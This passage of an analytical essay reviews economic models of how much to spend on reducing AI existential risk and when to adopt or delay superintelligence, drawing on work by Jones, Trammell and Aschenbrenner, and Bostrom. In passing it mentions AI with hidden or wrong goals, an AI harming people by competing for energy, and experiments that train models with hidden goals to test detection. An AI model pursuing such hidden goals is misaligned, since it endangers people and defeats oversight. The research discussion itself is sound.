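Jones rewrites this using the effectiveness of spending, η, which is the percentage fall in risk when safety spending rises by 1%. By this definition, D × z equals η × δ. Multiplying both sides by z and dividing by u′(c) × c gives the rule

z/c = η × δ × V/(u′(c) × c)

Safety spending relative to consumption equals the spending's effectiveness times the risk times the value of remaining life, measured in units of consumption. The usual value of a statistical life, $10 million, is about 180 times the $56,000 that the average American consumed in 2023.

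For a rough estimate, Jones takes a risk of 1% and supposes that 1% more spending would lower it by 0.01% of itself, from 1% to 0.9999%:

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

Jones concludes that spending at least 1.8% of GDP could be optimal. In dollars, the same calculation gives $1,000 per person ($10 million × 1% × 0.01).

### How spending lowers the risk

The full model replaces the fixed effectiveness with a function in which each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. In simplified notation, with z now measured in years' worth of GDP, it is

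δ = δ₀ × (1 − j + j × (1 − k)^z)

Here δ₀ is the starting risk, j is the share of it that spending can remove, and k is the fraction of that share removed by spending one year's GDP. Jones sets δ₀ at 1% and both j and k at one half. Spending one year's GDP then lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and spending a second year's GDP lowers it to 0.625%. Further spending brings the risk closer to 0.5% but never below it.

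Because the danger comes after ten years, a typical 40-year-old would lose 30 years of life rather than 40. Jones therefore reduces the value of life to $7.5 million and discounts it by 1% a year, which makes it worth about 122 years of consumption. Risk aversion, γ, is 2. The table shows the results for the baseline and when one assumption is changed at a time.

| Assumption changed | Best spending (% of GDP a year) | Remaining risk |
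|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| Money can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8 | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable part | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable part | 12.5 | 0.57% |
| Value of life of $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
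| Value of life of $15 million | 20.2 | 0.62% |
| Danger comes after 5 years | 16.9 | 0.78% |
| Danger comes after 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5 | 0.56% |

The best budget can be smaller when spending is more effective. If spending a year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk instead of half, the best budget falls from 15.8% to 12.5%, because it takes less spending to remove most of that risk.

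### When the best budget is zero

If the first dollar of safety spending is worth less than a dollar, the planner should spend nothing, since later dollars do even less. With this risk function, the value of the first dollar is

δ₀ × j × log(1/(1−k)) × value of remaining life in years of consumption

At the baseline, this is 1% × 0.5 × 0.69 × 122 = 0.42. A dollar buys 42 cents' worth of safety, so the best budget is zero.

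Jones gets 15.8% because the paper's version of this formula includes an extra factor of ten, the number of years in the period. The model measures income and spending over ten-year periods but the value of life in years of consumption. Spending 1% of GDP a year for ten years costs 10% of a year's GDP, but the paper compares the benefit with a cost of only 1%.

In the baseline, spending 15.8% of $56,000 every year for ten years costs about $88,000 per person. This lowers the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000 even at the full $10 million per life. Jones also estimates that people would pay about 60% of one year's GDP to remove all the removable risk, yet the baseline budget adds up to 158% of a year's GDP and removes only two thirds of that risk.

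With matching units, the first dollar spent on reducing the risk brings less than a dollar of benefit in every row of the table except the last, which counts one future generation. In that row it brings about $1.55, and the best budget is about 4.9% of GDP a year instead of 29.5%. The rough estimate also shrinks, because $1,000 per person is 1.8% of one year's consumption, or 0.18% a year if people pay it over ten years.

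Even after the correction, a large budget can still be justified if the risk is higher. With the other baseline values unchanged, some spending is worthwhile once the starting risk exceeds 2.4%. The best budget is 8.3% of GDP a year at a risk of 5%, and 15.8%, Jones's figure, at a risk of 10%. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. But these estimates weren't specifically for the next ten years, and Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, lists reasons to distrust such estimates, including overconfidence and the way the questions were framed.

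### Ten million simulations

To allow for uncertainty, Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random. The starting risk ranged from 0 to 2%, the share of it that spending could remove from 0 to 100%, and the fraction of that share removed by spending a year's GDP from 0 to 99%. The value of life ranged from $5 million to $15 million, and the time until the danger arrives from 5 to 20 years. Jones also tried a version that counts one future generation and another with starting risks of up to 10%.

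| Result | Main version | One future generation counts too | Starting risk up to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average best spending | 8.1% of GDP | 18.4% | 20.7% |
| Runs with spending of at least 1% of GDP | 65% | 84% | 87% |
| Runs with no spending | 33% | 15% | 13% |

The runs with no spending are mostly those in which the risk is low and spending would do little to reduce it. Jones's main conclusion, that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is usually justified, comes from these simulations.

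They have the same mismatch of units as the baseline. An approximate recalculation with matching units suggests that spending anything would be worthwhile in only about 15% of runs in the main version, and in about half if the starting risk can be as high as 10%.

The 65% share of runs also depends on the ranges Jones chose, so it isn't the probability that spending 1% of GDP would be right. A planner has to set one budget without knowing which run describes the world, so the average value of the first dollar is more useful than the share of runs. With matching units, that average is about 52 cents in the main version and $2.60 if the risk ranges up to 10%. The case for spending on this scale therefore depends on whether the average risk is nearer 1% or 5%, which the simulations can't determine.

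### How much safety does a dollar buy?

Nobody has measured how effective safety spending is. Jones calls the rough value of 0.01 plausible, and Lashkari marks it with two question marks. In the full model, raising spending 1% above the baseline budget lowers the risk by 0.275% of its previous level, over 25 times as much as in the rough estimate.

If each life is valued at $10 million, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion. Spending $1 billion is then worthwhile for the United States if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least 3 in 10 million. In slides from August 2025, Jones says it is straightforward to justify spending $100 billion, about a third of 1% of GDP. If the United States spent that much every year for ten years, the spending would have to lower the risk by about 0.03 percentage points to be worthwhile. Jones's own risk function implies that it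 would lower the risk by about 0.01 points.

That function may be too pessimistic about small budgets. It makes the first billion dollars hardly more effective than the hundredth, but in a neglected field the first projects might be far more valuable than later ones. The function could also be too optimistic, because it assumes that spending never does harm. One commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (OOMs are orders of magnitude) worries that spending $100 billion a year could make things worse. The commenter notes that many people working on AI risk already accuse each other of increasing it.

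Researchers could get some evidence by training models with hidden bad goals, giving separate teams different budgets to find and remove the goals, and measuring how success rises with spending. This would show whether more spending produces better methods, but not whether those methods would work on a superintelligence. Experts could also give subjective estimates of how much particular projects would lower the risk, which is the number that matters most for setting the budget.

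### Covid-19 and asteroids

Jones's paper opens by comparing the risk from AI to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back on economic activity to avoid the disease. Jones suggests that a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile if AI is at least as dangerous.

Most of that loss occurred within about a year. Scaled up from a 0.3% risk to a 1% risk, it would be about 13% of one year's GDP, or 1.3% a year for ten years, which is close to the 1% of GDP that Jones recommends. But the comparison leaves out how many deaths the lost output prevented, so it is not evidence of whether spending on AI safety would work.

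Jones acknowledges that the pandemic was short and that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. In 2020, Jones and two co-authors estimated that Americans would give up 28% of a year's consumption to avoid a mortality rate of 0.44%. The actual loss was far smaller, even allowing for the lower death rate.

Chevalier (2025) points out in *Existential AI risk* that people who stayed at home during the pandemic protected themselves more than they protected others, and that a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. But a country that prevented extinction would protect everyone, including countries that paid nothing. What Americans spent to avoid Covid-19 may therefore not show what they would pay to protect the whole world.

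Chevalier prefers a comparison with asteroids, which also threaten people everywhere. Chevalier starts with a chance of about 2.4 in a million per year that an asteroid devastates all or a large part of the United States, and guesses that American defence programmes have halved this. Over ten years, that lowers the risk by 1.2 in 100,000, or about 4,080 expected deaths in a population of 340 million. Using a generous cost estimate of $3 billion, the United States spent about $0.75 million per life saved, a tenth of the $7.5 million in Jones's model.

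Taken literally, this would reduce Jones's rough estimate from $1,000 to about $100 per person. But Chevalier doesn't conclude that lives are worth only $0.75 million. The public may find it hard to judge very small probabilities, since in a 2023 survey only 9% of Americans thought NASA shouldn't work on asteroid defence. The calculation also assumes that further spending would be as effective as past spending. If the cheapest work is already done, the government may have had good reason to stop.

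Asteroid defence is also easier to test than AI safety. In 2022, NASA changed the path of a harmless asteroid by hitting it with a spacecraft. Nobody can yet test a method for controlling superintelligence in the same way.

Lashkari suggests climate change as another comparison, and says the United States spends about 0.6–1.2% of GDP on preventing it. This shows that a rich country can spend about as much on a long-term danger as Jones recommends. But climate scientists can predict the effects of cutting emissions much better than anyone can predict the effects of spending on AI safety.

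### What complete safety would be worth

Growiec and Prettner calculate how much consumption the planner would give up to eliminate the risk. With log utility (γ = 1), 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, they find that the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction.

The calculation compares the welfare of a risky AI with that of a safe one. If W is total welfare with a safe AI, a 10% risk costs 0.1 × W. Now suppose people avoid the risk but keep only a fraction E of their consumption. With log utility, this lowers everyone's utility by log(1/E) each year, however rich they are, for a discounted total of log(1/E)/ρ. Setting the two losses equal gives

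log(1/E) = 0.1 × ρ × W

For an economy growing at rate g,

ρ × W = log C₀ + g/ρ

where C₀ is again today's consumption in multiples of the survival minimum, about 47,000. This makes ρ × W equal to 10.76 + 10, or 20.76. So log(1/E) is 2.076, E is 0.125, and people would give up the other 87.5%.

The unrealistically high value of life in their model matters much less here than it did for their risk cutoffs. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, ρ × W is 16 and people would still give up 80% of their consumption. Rapid growth makes this sacrifice tolerable. When consumption grows by 30% a year, it rises eightfold in seven years, so permanently giving up seven eighths of it is like getting rich seven years later. The first years would still be very hard, because the average American's consumption would fall from $56,000 to $7,000.

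The planner would also give up a lot to avoid much smaller dangers. It would give up about 25% of consumption to avoid a 1% chance of immediate extinction followed by a 1% chance of extinction after 50 years. Growiec and Prettner report that when γ is above 1, the planner would give up almost everything to prevent extinction.

These figures are the most that complete safety could be worth, not the amount the planner should spend. The planner should spend $1 billion if a $1 billion test could remove a 10% risk, and nothing if no known method worked, even though willingness to pay would be 87.5% of consumption in both cases. Jones uses a model to try to answer the harder question of how much to spend when each dollar removes only part of the risk.

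Growiec and Prettner conclude from their results that the world spends far too little on safety. That conclusion also requires some evidence that more spending would improve safety. The calculation does show that a method that reliably removed even a small risk would be worth adopting at almost any realistic price.

### Do future generations need to count?

Longtermists, who put great moral weight on the far future, argue that preventing extinction is urgent because so many people could live later. Shulman and Thornley say in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that a democratic government can't base its policy on this reasoning, because it implies that governments should reduce the risk even if that requires extreme sacrifices from people alive today. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which considers only the present generation, already justifies spending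 much more on preventing catastrophes.

They would let governments go a little further and count what citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future people. A longtermist could object that caring about later generations needn't require extreme sacrifices, since people can give the future extra weight without letting it override everything else.

Jones supports their main point and therefore excludes future generations from the baseline. Once the units match, whether the point holds depends on the size of the budget and the quality of the project. A $1 billion project that lowers the risk by one in a million is worth more than $3 billion to living Americans alone. A programme costing several percent of GDP may be worthwhile only if future generations are counted. At a starting risk of 1%, including one future generation raises the best budget in Jones's model from zero to 4.9% of GDP.

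### What the world spends, and why some economists object

The software engineer Stephen McAleese estimates that the world spent a little over $100 million on reducing existential risk from AI in 2024, according to *Future-proofing*, DT Next's reprint of a 2025 New York Times article. His figure is based on grant databases, so it may miss much of what AI companies spend on their own safety research. Growiec and Prettner cite an earlier estimate of about $50 million in 2020, and a count of around 400 people working on AI alignment in 2022.

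Jones's recommendation is far higher than these figures. One percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year. Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". The corrected rough estimate supports this, since $1,000 per American over ten years is still about $34 billion a year, or more than 300 times McAleese's figure. But the full model with matching units gives an optimal spending level of zero at the same 1% risk. The results differ because the two calculations are based on different guesses about how much the first few billion dollars would achieve.

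Another commenter on the forum post objects that charities in poor countries can save a life for about $5,000, roughly 1/2,000 of the $10 million per life that Jones uses. At $5,000 per life, $1 billion saves 200,000 people. To save as many lives on average, $1 billion of AI safety work would have to lower the chance of human extinction by about 24 in a million, around 80 times the reduction needed to pass an American cost-benefit test. This is a strong argument about where a donor should give the next dollar, but it is weaker for a government protecting its own citizens, and the charities could not spend hundreds of billions of dollars at the same low cost per life.

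The economist Joshua Gans argues that the only known way to reduce the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI development dramatically, and that this won't happen because AI is too valuable. He also argues that an AI would have no reason to kill people in self-defence, because they would have no reason to threaten something so useful to them. But an AI could also harm people by competing with them for energy, even if they didn't threaten it. Gans is more worried about people using AI to do harm before it becomes superintelligent, and safety spending could address that too.

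Lashkari also objects that Jones's model treats safety spending as separate from the pace of AI development, when most proposals for reducing the risk would affect how quickly companies can build AI. The downsides of these proposals would then include delayed benefits as well as the money spent, and some of the reduction in risk might come from the delay.

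## Whether faster growth raises or lowers total risk

If safety measures slow AI down, as Lashkari expects, their value depends partly on whether slower progress is safer. In the adopt-or-refuse models, it is safer by assumption. In Jones's model, for example, a planner who refuses the AI faces no extinction risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner drop this assumption in the December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*. A society that stopped inventing things would still face the risk from nuclear weapons, which already exist.

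Their argument uses Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risk and transition risk. State risk is the danger of living at a given level of technology, such as the yearly chance of nuclear war in a world with nuclear weapons. Transition risk is the danger of moving to a new level, such as switching on an AI whose behaviour nobody can predict.

### Less time at each level of technology

Suppose that all danger is state risk, so the yearly hazard h depends only on the level of technology, A. The total hazard, H, is the sum of the yearly hazards, and the chance of surviving forever is e^(−H). If technology grows at rate g, moving up by a small amount dA takes dA/(g × A) years. Adding up the hazard over levels of technology instead of years gives

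H = ∫ h(A)/(g × A) dA

Doubling the growth rate halves the time spent at every level, and therefore halves the total hazard.

Suppose the hazard is 0.2% a year today, rises to 1% once technology has doubled, returns to 0.2% after a second doubling and disappears after a third. At 2% growth, each doubling takes about 35 years, so the total hazard is 35 × (0.2% + 1% + 0.2%), or about 0.49. At 4% growth, each doubling takes half as long, so the total is about 0.24.

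| Growth per year | Extinction risk in the first 35 years | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7% | 100% |
| 2% | 7% | 38% |
| 4% | 19% | 22% |
| 10% | 9% | 9% |

Raising growth from 2% to 4% lowers the total risk but nearly triples the risk over the first 35 years, because the dangerous period starts sooner. People living through those years might well conclude that faster growth had been a mistake.

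Trammell and Aschenbrenner note in their slides that concern for the short term can therefore be a reason to slow technology down. In the example, if yearly welfare would otherwise be constant, a planner with a 5% discount rate loses 5.7% of the future's value at 2% growth and 7.0% at 4% growth, and so prefers slower growth on safety grounds. A more patient planner, with a 1% discount rate, loses 24% at 2% growth and 17% at 4% growth, and so prefers faster growth.

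All of this requires the hazard to fall towards zero over time. If it always stays above some fixed positive level, the total hazard is infinite and extinction is certain at any growth rate. Stagnation guarantees this outcome because it holds the hazard constant. Losing technology doesn't help either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to the technology of 1924. The hazard might be lower at first, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

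"Forever" here doesn't account for natural disasters such as asteroid impacts, whose estimated chance of causing human extinction is less than 1 in 870,000 a year.

### Why the danger might rise and then fall

According to the December 2024 version of the paper, advanced technology should become safe because richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety.

Let A now be the most that people could consume, and x the fraction they actually consume. They give up the rest to reduce the danger, for example by paying for disease monitoring or by banning a profitable but risky process. Consumption is C = A × x, and the hazard is

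h = h₁ × A^a × x^b

where h₁ is a constant. The exponent a describes how much new technology raises the hazard if society does nothing about it, and b describes how much giving up consumption lowers it. If a is 1, doubling technology doubles the hazard. If b is 2, consuming 10% less lowers it by 19%.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that a is above 0, so technology is dangerous on balance, and that b is above 1, so the first sacrifices achieve more than later ones. They also need b to be greater than a. Replacing x with C/A shows why:

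h = h₁ × C^b/A^(b−a)

If b is greater than a, a society that keeps its consumption constant and puts all further growth into safety becomes steadily safer. Otherwise, the hazard can approach zero only if consumption does too.

The planner gives up consumption until a further 1% would cost as much as the added safety is worth. With V as the discounted value of humanity's future, this means

C^(1−γ) = b × h × V

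The left side is the benefit of consuming proportionally more, and the right side is the harm from the extra hazard. While society is poor, the left side is larger even if people consume everything they can, so the planner spends nothing on safety and the hazard rises with technology. If γ is above 1, the left side shrinks as people get richer, while V levels off because utility has a ceiling. Eventually the planner starts to spend on safety, and the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall the existential risk Kuznets curve, after the environmental Kuznets curve, a similar inverted U that economists have proposed for pollution.

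Survival forever is possible in this model only if γ is above 1. The hazard then eventually falls at a constant percentage rate each year,

g × (b−a)(γ−1)/(b+γ−1)

and a hazard that falls this way adds up to a finite total. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls only in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of years. That is too slow, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. If γ is below 1, the hazard levels off above zero.

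In that last case, faster growth can bring extinction sooner. With γ = 0.5, a = 1, b = 2, and discount and growth rates of 2% each, the hazard settles at 0.5% a year, and humanity could then expect to last about 200 years. If the hazard is 0.1% a year today, stopping growth now would keep it at that level, and humanity could expect to last 1,000 years.

The main simulation uses the same values except that γ is 1.5. It starts in 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. The parameters put the hazard at about 0.1% a year today, a figure from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate change. The hazard peaks around 2049 at nearly 0.2%, and the chance of surviving forever, counted from 2024, is about 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by 0.7 percentage points.

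Less than a tenth of the simulation's total hazard from 2024 onward comes before the peak. The rest comes during the long decline, when the hazard rate eventually falls by only 0.4% a year. The benefit of permanently faster growth therefore depends mainly on how willing people will be to pay for safety many centuries from now.

### How fast technology has to grow

Positive growth isn't always enough. If technology grows in proportion to t^k, so that its percentage growth rate keeps falling, Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that humanity can survive forever only if

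k > (b+γ−1)/((b−a)(γ−1))

With the simulation's values, k must be above 5.

Semi-endogenous growth theory implies a much lower k if the number of researchers stops growing. Technology then grows in proportion to t^k, where k = 1/(1−φ), so k is only 0.5 if 1−φ is 2. Long-run survival would require k to be above 2 even if safety spending were extremely effective. Together, the two theories imply that a society with a constant number of researchers and no automated research would eventually go extinct, although this could take many centuries. Automating research could remove the limit set by the number of researchers, so in this model AI might be necessary for long-run survival as well as dangerous. But the argument treats AI only as a source of faster research and leaves out any danger it poses beyond that of other technology.

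### Danger from the act of inventing

Suppose society plans ten experiments, each with a 1% chance of killing everyone. The total risk is 9.6% whether society runs them over ten years or a hundred. Running them sooner brings the danger forward without changing its size, and only cancelling experiments reduces it.

To allow for this kind of danger, Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the hazard depend on the speed of technological change:

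h = h₁ × A^a × (dA/dt)^ζ × x^b

If ζ is 1, doubling the speed of progress doubles the yearly hazard but halves how long it lasts, so the total hazard stays the same. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed quadruples the yearly hazard, so the total doubles. This could happen if researchers had less time to learn from one experiment before starting the next. If ζ is below 1, faster progress lowers the total.

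A simple example shows what happens when both kinds of risk are present. Let the yearly hazard be s + q × g², where s is the state risk and q × g² is the transition risk. Technology takes log(2)/g years to double, so the hazard for each doubling is

log(2) × (s/g + q × g)

Faster growth reduces the first term and increases the second. The safest growth rate is √(s/q).

Suppose the state risk is 0.1% a year and growth of 2% a year adds a transition risk of 0.01% a year. The safest growth rate is then 6.3%, with a hazard of 2.2% per doubling of technology. The hazard per doubling is 3.8% at growth of either 2% or 20%.

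2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes a passage from the December 2025 version saying that, in general, the safest growth rate can be finite but stays positive as long as there is any state risk. In the example, as growth approaches zero, each doubling takes so long that state risk builds up without limit.

The safest growth rate can be positive but still very low. If the transition risk were 100 times as large, the safest rate would fall from 6.3% to 0.63%, well below today's growth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say the safest rate "may easily be high", but this depends on the relative size of two risks that nobody has measured.

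Transition risk also changes Jones's conclusion that a planner should stop using a dangerous AI once people are rich enough. His models correspond to a ζ of 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that, without safety spending, stopping permanently is best only when ζ is exactly 1. If ζ is above 1, progress is almost risk-free when it is slow enough, so the planner should slow down but never stop. If ζ is below 1, a fast enough jump to better technology is almost risk-free.

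Safety spending makes faster growth look better. Once the planner has begun to give up consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk whenever

ζ < 1 + b/(γ−1)

With the simulation's values, ζ can be as high as 5 because this model lets one safety measure protect against many experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases works like this, but protective equipment doesn't, because every laboratory needs its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say the model overstates this advantage and doesn't settle how growth affects transition risk. For AI, a general method for detecting hidden goals might protect against many systems, while the cost of testing would rise with the number of systems.

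### From Russian roulette to the safest growth rate

The argument has changed considerably since Jones's *Life and Growth* (2016). In its simplest model, which Jones compares to Russian roulette, each new technology carries a small chance of killing everyone, and a society that stops inventing is perfectly safe. If γ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, is above 1, society should eventually stop. In a richer model, researchers can also work on technologies that save lives. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* explains that growth isn't bad in this model, but researchers who work on it can't work on safety, which becomes the better use of their time.

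Aschenbrenner's first draft, the 2019 forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, introduced the inverted U for existential risk and suggested that humanity may be living in a "time of perils", able to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to pay for safety. *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)*, Aschenbrenner's popular essay based on the 2020 version, concluded that "it is stagnation that is risky".

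In those early versions, population growth determined the overall pace of research, so faster growth meant faster population growth. The claim that faster growth lowered total risk was based on numerical estimates.

Trammell then joined as an author, and the 2024 versions replaced the research sector with a technology path set outside the model. This made it possible to prove the effect of growth for a wide range of hazard functions, and to separate the effect of time spent at each level of technology from the effect of safety policy. It also left the source of technology unexplained.

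Trammell and Aschenbrenner narrowed their claim during 2024. In one abstract, they expected acceleration in general to lower the risk. In a later one, they limited the claim to a "sector-neutral acceleration", in which all technologies arrive sooner, and listed two exceptions: extreme policy failures and danger that comes from acceleration itself.

The December 2025 version examines which growth rate is safest, rather than whether faster growth is safer. Below that rate, faster growth raises both income and the chance of survival, so the planner faces no trade-off. Above it, the planner must weigh higher income against a higher risk of extinction, as in Jones's models.

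### When AI is itself the main danger

A commenter in the forum thread *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* points out that the case for growth is weaker if risk is low now and AI would raise it to a very high peak. Stopping before the peak might then be better than passing through it quickly.

Whether this is right depends on the rate ρ at which the planner discounts the future. Suppose that humanity faces a constant hazard h without AI, while an AI carries a one-off extinction probability δ and, if it goes well, removes all other dangers. If yearly welfare is otherwise constant, the planner loses a fraction h/(ρ+h) of the future's value by refusing the AI and a fraction δ by adopting it. The table shows the highest δ that the planner would accept for safety alone, ignoring any gain in income.

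| Hazard without AI | ρ = 3% | ρ = 1% | ρ = 0.1% | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% a year | 0.3% | 1% | 9% | Any risk below 100% |
| 0.1% a year | 3% | 9% | 50% | Any risk below 100% |
| 1% a year | 25% | 50% | 91% | Any risk below 100% |

The last column is equivalent to minimising the chance that extinction ever happens. By that standard, an AI with a 99% chance of killing everyone immediately is better than a permanent hazard of 0.01% a year, under which humanity would last 10,000 years on average. The growth rate that minimises total risk may therefore be one that few people would call safe. A planner with a 1% discount rate would reject the AI if its chance of killing everyone were above 1%.

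The table also favors AI, because it assumes that a successful AI ends all other dangers and that people can't reduce them in any other way. Without AI, people could still develop vaccines or negotiate over nuclear weapons.

Another forum post, *Book Review*, argues that the case for growth applies mostly to static risks, which stay the same for long periods, and less to transition risks. Misaligned AI could be either. An AI that has the wrong goals and acts on them at once is a transition risk, and if ζ is 1, its danger is the same whether it arrives in 2030 or 2050. Delay then helps only if people use the time to make the AI safer. An AI whose goals might go wrong at any time while it runs is a static risk, and moving quickly to a safer system would help. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models the final stage of AI development with both kinds of risk.

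### When only AI speeds up

The result for a sector-neutral acceleration doesn't apply if dangerous technology speeds up and protection against it doesn't. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety improves on a fixed timetable. With a starting hazard of 1% a year, it becomes

h = 1% × A/(1+t)²

Suppose technology grows as A = (1+t)^k, so that a higher k means faster growth. The total hazard is then 1%/(1−k) as long as k is below 1. The total extinction risk is 2% if k is 0.5, 10% if k is 0.9, and 63% if k is 0.99. Extinction is certain once k reaches 1.

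An AI that automated all research might come closer to speeding up everything, including safety work. But AI companies may automate their own software research first, while new laws, international agreements and long-term tests of AI systems would still take years. The order in which technologies arrive could then matter more than the average speed. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, Trammell is studying how speed and order affect catastrophic risk, and how much research is slowed by experiments that must be run one after another.

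### When safety policy is slow or badly coordinated

The inverted U also requires someone to respond to the danger. In the worked example with three doublings of technology, raising growth from 2% to 4% cut the total risk from 38% to 22%. If governments instead needed 35 years to bring the 1% hazard under control, however fast technology moved, faster growth would reduce the total risk only to 34%. If technology also kept advancing during those 35 years and raised the hazard to 2% for the second half, the total risk would rise to 45%.

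Actual policy appears far from what the planner would choose. Shulman and Thornley estimate that $400 billion of well-targeted spending over ten years would lower existential risk over that decade from 1.85% to 1.75% or less. Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate that this implies a b of about 87, compared with 2 in their simulation. With the higher value, the simulation's planner would already be giving up about 3.5% of consumption, roughly $2.5 trillion a year worldwide, and the yearly hazard would be 0.005% instead of 0.1%. Explicit spending on existential risk was only about $100 million in 2020, though this leaves out the cost of regulation and many projects that also prevent smaller disasters. Either safety spending is much less effective than Shulman and Thornley believe, or societies don't respond to danger as the model assumes.

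The philosopher David Thorstad questions whether getting richer would lead to the right response. According to the forum post *Summary*, he considers the inverted U the best argument that today's dangers are temporary, but objects that the 2020 model links existential risk to consumption. The most worrying risks plausibly come from new technology, and consuming less might do little to reduce them.

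Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their 2024 model is robust to this criticism. The model makes the hazard depend directly on technology, which addresses part of the objection. But it still assumes that giving up enough consumption can offset any danger from technology, since b is greater than a. If nobody knew how to control a superintelligence at any price, spending more would not lower the hazard, though a ban might, but only if everyone obeyed it.

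Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that poor policy more generally could weaken or reverse their result, but they argue that policy failure would have to be severe and lasting to outweigh the benefit of reaching a richer, more careful society sooner. Growiec and Prettner name a lack of coordination as one thing that could prevent risk from falling.

The model's result is about technology in general, and part of the benefit of growth comes from reaching strict regulation sooner. Some readers have drawn stronger conclusions than this supports. The newsletter post *AI acceleration*, for example, concludes from the 2024 version that slowing AI progress may be the biggest risk of all. Trammell and Aschenbrenner oppose slowing technology across the board, but they state that they are not arguing against regulating risky technologies. They favour safety measures that target particular dangers without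 slowing general progress much.

Competition between AI companies could cause the kind of lasting failure that would overturn their result. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race between firms to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Above a certain market size, the firms race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Economic growth that enlarged the market could push firms past that point, so growth alone would not make them more careful. In some versions of the model, mergers, limits on resources or binding commitments improve the outcome.

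## Choosing the pace: delay, safety research and competition

A planner who finds an AI too dangerous today can wait and adopt it later if researchers make it safer. Extinction is permanent, whereas growth that arrives ten years late keeps most of its value. But people go without the extra income and longer lives in the meantime, and competing companies may be unwilling to wait.

### When waiting beats both adopting and refusing

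Suppose the one-off extinction probability, δ, falls as researchers learn more. To keep the comparison simple, suppose also that a year without AI is always worth the same, and that a successful AI is worth the same whenever it arrives. The planner should then wait as long as

yearly fall in δ > ρ × (δ* − δ)

Both sides are fractions of the value of a future with a successful AI. The left side is the safety gained by waiting a year. On the right, δ* − δ is the advantage of adopting now over never adopting, and a year's delay loses a fraction ρ of it. The risk cutoff, δ*, accounts for forgone growth and preventable deaths, since it is higher when AI would bring more growth or save more lives. If δ is above δ*, adopting now is worse than never adopting, so waiting loses nothing.

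If δ falls at a steady rate of s a year, the planner should adopt once it reaches

δ* × ρ/(ρ + s)

That level is 3.7% with a cutoff of 16%, a discount rate of 3% and a risk that falls by 10% a year. The table compares total welfare with that of a planner who never adopts.

| Risk today | Adopt now | Best wait | Adopt after the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +13.1% | 3 years | +13.4% |
| 10% | +7.1% | 10 years | +10.9% |
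| 30% | −16.7% | 21 years | +7.8% |

In the last row, a planner who could only adopt or refuse the AI would refuse it and lose a benefit worth almost 8% of the future. If the risk is falling, the cutoffs in the adopt-or-refuse models are therefore too high to guide when to adopt. At a risk of 15%, adopting this AI is still better than never adopting it, but much worse than waiting a few years.

The optimal delay before adopting AI is shorter if the AI saves lives. In Jones's yes-or-no model, with γ at 2 and growth of 10% with AI and zero without it, the highest acceptable risk is 12% if AI doesn't affect deaths and 34% if it halves them. With the same yearly fall in risk, the planner would adopt AI when the risk reaches 2% in the first case and nearly 6% in the second, about ten years earlier.

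### Waiting while people die

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives preventable deaths the most weight. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness, since about 170,000 people die every day without it. He counts only the interests of people already alive, who have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. On those numbers, launching immediately is better than never launching as long as the risk that superintelligence kills everyone is below 97%.

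Even so, waiting is often better than launching immediately. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the rule above gives a wait of about nine years. If it falls by only 1% a year, people should launch now, because they would die of other causes before the AI became much safer. If it falls by 50% a year, five years are enough. Bostrom also finds that the best delay is longest when safety improves moderately slowly, and most of his best delays are under ten years.

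Discounting lengthens the wait in this model, because the centuries of life that people would gain count for less. At a discount rate of 3%, the wait grows from nine years to almost twelve. If life after AI is also much better than life now, discounting can shorten the wait, because impatient people want the improvement soon.

A planner who counts future generations has less reason to hurry. Those generations would benefit from a successful AI whether it arrived in 2030 or 2040, but extinction would mean they never lived. For a planner who cares only about avoiding extinction, Bostrom cites Damon Binder's rule that AI should be launched when the proportional yearly gain in the chance of surviving the launch has fallen to the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. If that background risk is 0.1% a year and the risk from AI falls by a tenth each year, the planner should launch when the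 AI risk reaches about 1%, because another year's delay would then reduce it by only about 0.1 percentage points.

### A pause in Jones's model

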